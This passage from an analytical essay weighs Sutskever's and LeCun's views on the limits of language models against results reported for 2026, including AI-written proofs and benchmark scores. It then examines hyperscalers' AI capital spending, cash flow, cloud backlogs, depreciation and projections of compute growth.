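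Verdict reports that Bloomberg put Nvidia's investment in SSI at $5 billion. At Foxconn's price for a Vera Rubin data center, $5 billion would buy about 230,000 H100e, or 13% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Nvidia examined SSI's closely guarded research before investing, which is some evidence that the work is promising. But Nvidia also won SSI as a customer from Google, so it had reason to invest even if it was unsure about the research.

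SSI has yet to show any results in public. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, expected a first model within days, but no launch followed. Unnamed experts told the newspaper that the model could update its weights while reading a document, so it would keep learning after training. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* says SSI has about 50 employees and has released no model, product or paper in more than two years. It gives an 8% chance that SSI will release or announce anything in 2026.

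Learning during use would fit what Sutskever told Patel. He described a superintelligent AI as something like a very bright 15-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn any job. Companies would deploy copies as programmers or doctors, and the copies would improve through practice.

### LeCun on what language models lack

LeCun objects to language models themselves. He has argued for years that they have, at best, a primitive form of lasting memory, understanding of the physical world, and ability to reason and plan. At the RAISE conference in July 2026, he called such models a dead end and explained why he had left Meta to work on alternatives (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He was still at odds with the leading developers in October, when he told Forlini that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human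 extinction*).

LeCun's view of data is almost the opposite of Sutskever's. He thinks data is plentiful but mostly not text. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared a language model with a four-year-old child. The model's training text, 10 trillion tokens, amounts to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes per second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much.

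The comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of what a child sees is repetitive and people blind from birth still learn to reason well. LeCun answers the first objection by arguing that video is useful for learning because it has regular patterns. He often points out that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thinks evolution may have given them most of the vision they need.

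Planning is the other main difference. A person going from New York to Paris first decides to take a plane, then works out how to reach the airport, and finally how to move their legs. LeCun thinks an intelligent agent needs a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, so that it can compare plans at each level before it acts. A language model that generates one token at a time has no separate step for comparing plans, although it can write out a plan and revise it.

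### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is mathematical. In a talk in March 2023, he supposed that each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, this gives a 1,000-token answer a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no errors. With 10,000 tokens, the chance falls to about 0.005%. A model would have to make a tenth as many errors per token to write answers ten times as long with the same reliability.

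The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on both assumptions. The table shows what happens when each one changes while the average error rate stays at 0.1%.

| Assumption | Chance that 1,000 tokens contain no lasting error |
|---|---|
| Independent errors that the model never corrects | 37% |
| Errors that come in groups of ten | 90% |
| Independent errors, of which the model corrects 90% | 90% |
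| Independent errors, of which the model corrects 99% | 99% |

Errors often cluster, because one wrong step in a calculation makes the following lines wrong too, so the same number of wrong tokens falls in fewer answers. Models can also learn to check their work and start again, because reinforcement learning rewards a right answer even after a wrong first approach. LeCun acknowledged in the Fridman interview that independence between errors was a strong assumption, but he said any chance of error would still make long answers drift.

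External checks on a model's answers help even more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and software can recognize a valid proof. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. In fields where software can check the answer, developers can therefore make up for an unreliable model by paying for more compute.

### Predicting representations instead of words or pixels

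LeCun described his alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Its main component is a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which learns from video without trying to predict every detail. If a camera films a car on a tree-lined road, the car's next position is predictable but the movement of each leaf is not. A model that generates the next frame pixel by pixel has to produce the leaves as well. A JEPA can leave them out:

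1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the part of the video that the model can see into a list of numbers called a representation.
2. A similar encoder does the same for a part that the model cannot see, such as a hidden region or a later moment.
3. A predictor estimates the hidden part's representation from the visible part's.
4. Training adjusts the model to make the two representations of the hidden part more alike.

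The error is the distance between P(E(x)) and E′(y), where x is the visible part, y is the hidden part, E and E′ are the encoders, and P is the predictor.

This method fails if both encoders give every video the same representation, because the predictions are then perfect but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Ways to prevent it include making the encoder for the hidden part a slowly updated copy of the other encoder, and adding a penalty when the representations of different videos become too similar.

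An agent can use a JEPA to plan if the predictor also takes an action as input. The agent tries many sequences of actions in the model, picks the one that should bring it closest to the goal, carries out the first action, and then plans again.

Meta tested this with V-JEPA 2 in 2025, while LeCun was still there. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. Robot arms in two new laboratories then picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65–80% of attempts. Planning each action took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video. But V-JEPA 2 scored well below people, who got 85–95% on Meta's tests of physical reasoning. These results support LeCun's claim that abstract prediction is efficient, but give little reason to expect it to overtake language models at general reasoning.

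After leaving Meta, LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion, about what the four hyperscalers spend in half a day. According to the same article, researchers close to LeCun published theoretical support for JEPA's training target in May 2026 but found that current models are still brittle. Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued at a machine-learning conference in July that JEPA has a built-in advantage over world models that generate video (Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁*).

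Other researchers share LeCun's interest in world models. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes them as the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limits in language models. Some of these researchers build models that generate video, so they don't necessarily support JEPA.

### The proofs of November 2026

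On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas look almost the same, but the proofs establish that the permanent, unlike the determinant, can't be computed with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with versions for Lean, software that checks every step. Mathematicians also used AI that month to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

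These results refute the compounding-error argument as a general limit on language models. A single wrong step invalidates a proof, and these proofs are long. If a model needed a million tokens to find a proof and could not correct any errors, it would need an error rate below one in 1.4 million per token to succeed half the time. It is much more likely that the models made many errors and corrected them.

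They also refute the claim that such models can reason only in a primitive way. LeCun could reasonably answer that a system that produces many attempts and checks them does more than predict text, and resembles the search through possible plans that he recommends. But a language model still proposes each step, and developers got these results by improving and extending such models, which is hard to reconcile with calling them a dead end.

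The evidence is less damaging to Sutskever's view. Nobody could have trained a model on the solution to an open problem, so the proofs show that its mathematical skill goes well beyond practiced exercises. The comparison to a student who memorized every competition problem is therefore a poor one. But the models were trained on far more mathematics than any person could read, so their success does not contradict his claim that people learn more from each example. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, and a model that can prove theorems may still have poor judgment about running a business.

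### New games and easy pictures

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of learning. Its simple interactive games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

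To do this, a model must plan over many moves and remember what it has tried, so the scores count against LeCun's claim that language models cannot plan. They are harder to interpret as evidence against Sutskever. He thought models were bad at this kind of learning, where they have only a few moves to learn an unfamiliar game. But the rise from under 1% to more than 70% in eight months could also come from practice on similar games, as his account of test-inspired training would predict. Testing the same models on a new set of games of a different kind would help distinguish better learning from practice.

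Google researchers found weaknesses that these scores do not show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, on repeated tries and on slightly changed versions of a question. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with questions about text.

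The result supports LeCun's view that models trained mainly on text have a weaker grasp of images, but it doesn't prove that they need a different design. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so the 73% partly reflects their choice of questions. Developers may also be able to fix many of the errors with better image training. Recognizing what is in a picture is easier than predicting what will happen when someone pushes a cup off a table, and none of these tests measures how well a model would control a robot.

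The drop from about 97% to 86% fits Sutskever's description of models as less robust than people. A person who can answer an easy question can usually answer it again after a small change in wording. Taken together, the year's results leave the main claims in different positions:

| Claim | Made by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from larger pretraining runs have leveled off | Sutskever | no longer true |
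| The supply of human-written text will limit pretraining | Sutskever | still plausible, but has not stopped progress |
| 100 times more scale would not transform AI | Sutskever | untested |
| Models generalize far worse than people | Sutskever | weaker for reasoning, but still supported by uneven reliability |
| Errors accumulate until long answers fail | LeCun | refuted where models can check their work |
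| Language models cannot reason or plan | LeCun | refuted for mathematics and games, open for physical tasks |
| Language models understand the physical world poorly | LeCun | partly supported by visual errors |
| Language models lack lasting memory | LeCun | still largely true |

The claim about memory still holds because a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. An agent can save notes to a file and read them later, which is enough for many long tasks. But a model that has proved a theorem begins its next conversation with the same weights as before, while a mathematician would have learned from the work. Sutskever addresses much the same gap when he emphasizes learning after deployment.

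### What either view would mean for the hardware

The chips companies are buying in 2026 could still be useful if Sutskever or LeCun is right. SSI has moved from Google's TPUs to Nvidia's GPUs, both of which run today's language models, and Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on GPUs. JEPAs and language models both consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, so the same data center can train either. Sutskever said that anyone who wants to build the best system benefits from having much more compute.

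If Sutskever's forecast is right, human-like learning will also arrive too late to reduce the value of this year's purchases much. His range of 5 to 20 years, counted from November 2025, starts in late 2030. By then, most of the chips bought in 2026 will be too old for frontier training, and the companies will have written off much of what they paid for them. The buildings and power connections will last longer, but the companies can use them with whatever chips the new learning method needs.

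If Sutskever is right, developers should use more compute to test different ideas and less on the largest possible final run. Globes suggests that models that keep learning would reduce both the advantage of scale and the number of processors AI companies need. That might be true of training, but serving customers could take more hardware.

A server normally reads a model's weights once per step to produce the next token for many users. If the weights take up one terabyte of memory, 100 users can share that terabyte. If the model learned separately from each user and changed all its weights, the server would have to store and read 100 terabytes to do the same work. Changing only 1% of the weights for each user would reduce the total to about two terabytes. Whether continual learning needs more chips or fewer therefore depends on how much of the model has to change.

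LeCun's approach would move some computing out of large data centers. A robot catching a falling object cannot wait for a distant server, so it needs a chip on board. Training would still need data centers, since cameras record far more than a million hours of video. Predicting representations takes much less compute than generating every pixel, but developers could use the freed compute to train on more video or compare more plans.

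The owners could lose money even if the chips stay in use. Sutskever told Patel that if the current approach stalls, companies' models will become very similar, and the companies could then earn enormous revenue but perhaps no profit. The hardware would lose much of its value only if a new method needed so little compute that the existing chips could meet all the demand for it. SSI's decision to increase its compute tenfold suggests that Sutskever does not expect his own method to need so little.

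## Whether the spending can keep growing

The four companies will almost certainly spend more in 2027 than in 2026, but they can no longer pay for that growth with the cash their businesses bring in. Their combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Further growth depends on investors covering the difference and on cloud customers continuing to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic may account for more than a third of the cloud companies' order backlog.

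### How the cash ran down

Most of the fall came in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald puts the twelve-month total at $151 billion in June, so it dropped by $88 billion when that quarter replaced the third quarter of 2025 in the sum. If the fourth quarter brings an equal drop from a year earlier, the four companies will have spent about $26 billion more in 2026 than their operations brought in.

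Amazon is under the most strain. Its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion over the year, Herrera reports. Together with its spending on property and equipment, this implies that its cash from operations grew 29%, from about $131 billion to $169 billion, while the spending grew 82%. The other three companies still had combined free cash flow of about $105 billion over the twelve months, but in the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive.

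In the second quarter, Alphabet spent more cash than it took in for the first time in its history, according to Fortune (2026). The deficit was $5.9 billion that quarter and $9.1 billion in the third, when Alphabet paid $5.2 billion for a European fine. Without that payment, the deficit would have shrunk. But Alphabet's forecast implies it will spend $12–22 billion more in the fourth quarter than in the third, so the deficit will probably grow.

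### Share sales, bonds and purchase commitments

In June, Alphabet announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It was the largest stock offering ever (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*). Some of the money may arrive gradually, because the plan included long-term sale programs (Kitson, 2026, *Alphabet to raise $80bn by share issue to expand AI capabilities*). Meta's $35 billion sale and planned $60 billion program bring the two companies' total to about $180 billion, a quarter of what all four companies plan to spend in 2026.

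Alphabet's share sale could cover its deficits until about the end of 2027. Excluding the fine, its operations brought in about $47 billion in the third quarter, or $190 billion a year. If that grows 25%, in line with revenue, operations will bring in about $237 billion in 2027. Gerut puts expected capital spending that year at $300 billion, which would leave a gap of $63 billion. That gap is slightly more than what would remain of the sale's $84.8 billion after covering the deficits of late 2026.

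Another share sale could be harder. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its third-quarter results, erasing $500 billion of market value. After a fall of that size, the company would have to sell about 15% more shares to raise the same amount. Spending was only part of the reason for the fall. Growth in search revenue had also slowed, from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its results, although it was also spending at a record rate. Investors seem to tolerate the spending as long as the businesses that pay for it keep growing quickly.

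The companies also borrow. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Amazon sold $15 billion the following month. Interest is a small burden for companies this profitable. At 5%, $100 billion of debt would cost Alphabet $5 billion a year, about 3% of its current operating income. The greater risk is that the data centers will not earn enough to repay the debt when it falls due.

Alphabet's purchase commitments of $924 billion work in much the same way. With leases that have not started and other obligations, the total is $1.08 trillion, twice the company's annual revenue. In July, Fortune put its commitments and other obligations at more than $800 billion, so they may have grown by up to a third in one quarter. Paying the $924 billion evenly over five years would take $185 billion a year, nearly as much as Alphabet's entire capital budget for 2026. Not all of this will count as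 capex, but Alphabet has already committed a large part of its future spending. That makes a sudden cut unlikely, and it would make a fall in demand very expensive.

### Cloud revenue

Revenue in the third quarter rose 103% at Google Cloud, 48% at Azure and 39% at AWS. The three businesses brought in about $110 billion, up $39 billion from a year earlier. Annualized, that increase is $157 billion, compared with the $338 billion their parent companies spent on capex in 2025. The comparison is rough, because part of that capex went to the companies' own products and part of the revenue is unrelated to AI.

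The new business is also profitable so far. Google Cloud's operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That increase equals 48 cents of operating profit for each additional dollar of revenue, after depreciation on the equipment already in use.

Executives say they could sell more computing capacity if they had it. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply". She has an incentive to say this when her company is spending $170 billion, but Microsoft's earlier statements about the shortage were, if anything, too cautious. A year before, the company expected it to last until at least June 2026 (Foley (2025), in *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*), and it has lasted longer. Google Cloud's profit margin also widened to 36.2%, which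 would be surprising if cloud companies were cutting prices to fill empty data centers.

Amazon's Andy Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of annual revenue in five to ten years. AWS's third-quarter revenue was $184 billion at an annual rate, and two years of 40% growth would bring that to about $360 billion. Reaching $1 trillion by late 2031 would then require three more years of 40% growth, but reaching it by late 2036 would require only 14% a year.

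### How much of the backlog is OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft's backlog of contracted work was $677 billion at the end of September, up 73% in a year (Scott, 2026, *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition*). Alphabet's was $567.7 billion, according to Rijo. Google Cloud probably accounts for most of that. Its backlog was $240 billion at the end of 2025, so it has probably grown faster than Microsoft's. The table compares the backlogs with the contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed, in billions of dollars.

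| Company | Backlog, September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 677 | 250 | 45 | 44% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 578 | 138 | 110 | 43% |
| Alphabet | 568 | undisclosed | 115 | 20% |
| Total | 1,823 | 388 | 270 | 36% |

The shares are approximate. They include each contract at full value, although the cloud companies have already delivered part of the work. They also include Anthropic's contract with Microsoft, which may have entered the backlog only after September. On the other hand, they leave out OpenAI's contract with Google and anything Anthropic buys above its minimum.

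OpenAI also accounts for most of the growth in Microsoft's backlog. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* puts the backlog at $392 billion in September 2025, a month before OpenAI signed its $250 billion Azure contract. That contract equals 88% of the increase since September, and without it the backlog would have grown about 9%. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an analysis of company filings that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's current AI revenue to OpenAI.

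A backlog this concentrated is much weaker evidence of future demand than the same total spread across thousands of customers. OpenAI still depends on investors to pay part of its bills. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft could rent the chips to other customers, but OpenAI would be most likely to run short of money when demand for AI was weak and those customers also wanted fewer chips.

### What depreciation will do to profits

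Alphabet's $200 billion of spending in 2026 will add about $25 billion a year of depreciation if 65% of it goes to equipment that lasts six years and the rest to assets that last 20 years on average. That is more than the $21.1 billion the company recorded in depreciation on all its assets in 2025. On the same assumptions, spending $300 billion in 2027 would add another $38 billion a year.

The combined $63 billion equals 39% of Alphabet's annualized third-quarter operating income. Alphabet could absorb it if revenue kept growing 25% a year, which would add about $128 billion in revenue in the first year. Growth of 10% would add only $51 billion, and wages, electricity and other costs would take much of that.

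The next table applies the same method to all four companies. It assumes that 60% of their spending goes to equipment and the rest to assets that last 20 years, and that they spend $1 trillion in 2027.

| Purchases | Depreciation per year if equipment lasts six years | If it lasts four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, $730 billion | $88 billion | $124 billion |
| 2027, $1 trillion | $120 billion | $170 billion |
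| Both years | $208 billion | $294 billion |

Developers stop using a leading chip for frontier training about four years after its release. Companies can still justify depreciating their servers over six years if the chips earn enough from inference in their last years. If the chips don't, the companies are overstating their profits now and will have to record the missing cost later.

Depreciation also lags changes in spending. If the companies stopped raising their budgets, free cash flow would begin to recover as soon as revenue grew, but depreciation would keep rising for several years as new equipment replaced older, cheaper equipment in the accounts.

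### Plans and forecasts for 2027

None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* summarizes the largest published forecast, from the market research firm TrendForce.

| Forecaster | Companies | Spending in 2027 | Growth from 2026 |
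|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, reported by Gerut | Alphabet | $300 billion | 50% |
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | about $1 trillion | 37% |
| TrendForce | those four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | more than $1.5 trillion | 60% |

TrendForce's totals do not fit well with the four companies' own figures. It expects the nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, which implies about $465 billion in 2025. Subtracting the four companies' own figures leaves $55 billion for the other five in 2025 and $227 billion in 2026. Those five are unlikely to quadruple their spending in a year, so TrendForce probably counts some of the four companies' spending differently. The growth rate it forecasts after 2026 would take the four from $730 billion to almost $1.2 trillion, well above Fitzgerald's forecast.

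Forecasts made in the past year have mostly been too low, including the February guidance of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta and analysts' July estimate for Alphabet. TrendForce has raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50%. Microsoft's two cuts are the exception, although the larger one came mainly from lease accounting. Higher component prices caused part of the other companies' increases, so the forecasts were probably more accurate about the amount of equipment than about spending.

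*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a lower forecast from Jim Fontanelli of Arete, an equity research firm. He expects the four companies to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses generate in cash. If that period starts in 2026, spending would have to fall to about $535 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, which contradicts what the companies have told investors. If it starts in 2027, spending would average $900 billion a year. Either way, about a third of the money would have to come from savings, lenders or new shares.

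A similar calculation suggests the companies can finance Fitzgerald's forecast. Their operations brought in roughly $700 billion over the past twelve months. If that grows 20%, spending of $1 trillion would exceed it by about $160 billion, slightly less than the share sales that Alphabet and Meta have announced. At TrendForce's growth rate, the shortfall would be about $330 billion. The four could probably raise that once, but would have trouble doing so every year unless the data centers earned much more.

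### When two developers run out of headroom

Developers can also increase their compute without any increase in total spending, by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI argued in May that this source of growth may last only a few more years. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

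share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

The two developers' share of the world's AI compute supply would reach 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. It would pass 100% after 5.6 years. Before then, either the two developers have to grow more slowly or the world's supply has to grow as fast as they do.

The supply of compute could quadruple each year only if spending rose far more quickly than it does now. Chips provide about 30% more compute per dollar each year, so buying four times as much compute as the year before requires 3.1 times as much money. Starting from $1 trillion, annual spending would reach $3.1 trillion after one year, $9.5 trillion after two and $29 trillion after three, which is about a quarter of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

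The starting share of 20% is consistent with Epoch AI's later estimates, which put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute at 2.9 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. That is 18% of the chips then running if chips enter use one quarter after sale, or 24% if they take two quarters. Starting from 24% would mean reaching the limit about eight months sooner.

The growth rates matter much more, as the next table shows. All rows start from 20% at the end of 2025.

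| Yearly growth of the two developers | Yearly growth of the world | Share at the end of 2028 | Date the share would reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 47% | mid-2031 |
| 4 times | 2.4 times | 93% | early 2029 |
| 3 times | 2.4 times | 39% | early 2033 |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 32% | mid-2036 |

Epoch AI's projection for the world's AI compute now looks too high. Epoch assumed that hyperscalers' capex would keep growing about 70% a year, and the four companies' guidance for 2026 implies slightly more, 78%. But chip sales suggest that the world's total compute will grow only 2.3- to 2.5-fold in 2026. If spending then rises 37–60% in 2027 and chips improve at the usual rate, total compute will grow 2.0- to 2.2-fold that year. Even 70% growth in spending would increase it only about 2.3-fold.

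The estimate for the two developers is more plausible, at least for 2026. OpenAI planned to spend three times as much on compute as in 2025, which buys about four times as much compute at the usual rate of improvement. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. But OpenAI's plans for 2027 point to a slowdown. It forecasts power capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and Epoch AI calculates that 12 GW by the end of that year would mean capacity growing 2.5 times a year from 2025. With more efficient chips, computing power would grow about 3.5 times a year.

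OpenAI and Anthropic also cannot take all the chips. Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese companies used about 36% of the running total at the end of 2025 for their own models and products. If those companies keep that share, the two developers can have at most 64%, a limit they would reach in about four years at Epoch AI's growth rates. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, so competitors will sometimes give up capacity, but Google and Meta earn most of their money from products that need their own chips.

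Supply is growing more slowly than Epoch AI assumed, so the two developers will probably reach the limit around 2028 or 2029 if they keep quadrupling their compute. They are more likely to slow down first, because each fourfold increase requires about three times as much money as the year before.

### What flat spending would still deliver

If spending stopped growing after 2026, the world's compute would still increase, because companies would add new chips each year and keep most of the old ones. The table starts from the middle of the earlier estimates, with 47.5 million H100e sold by the end of 2026, including 27.5 million that year.

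| End of year | Chips improve 30% a year per dollar | No improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 47.5 million | 47.5 million |
| 2027 | 83 million | 75 million |
| 2028 | 130 million | 103 million |
| 2029 | 190 million | 130 million |

With normal improvement in chips, the total would quadruple in three years, but yearly growth would fall from 75% in 2027 to 47% in 2029. Scrapping old chips would make little difference by then, because companies bought so few before 2024.

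OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than that for a while. If their share of the world's compute reaches 33% at the end of 2026 and rises to 64% by the end of 2029, their compute would still almost double every year. After that, it could grow no faster than the world's total.

Flat budgets would also ease the strain on the companies' finances fairly quickly. If Amazon's cash from operations grew another 29%, it would reach about $217 billion within a year, almost enough to pay for $220 billion of capital spending.
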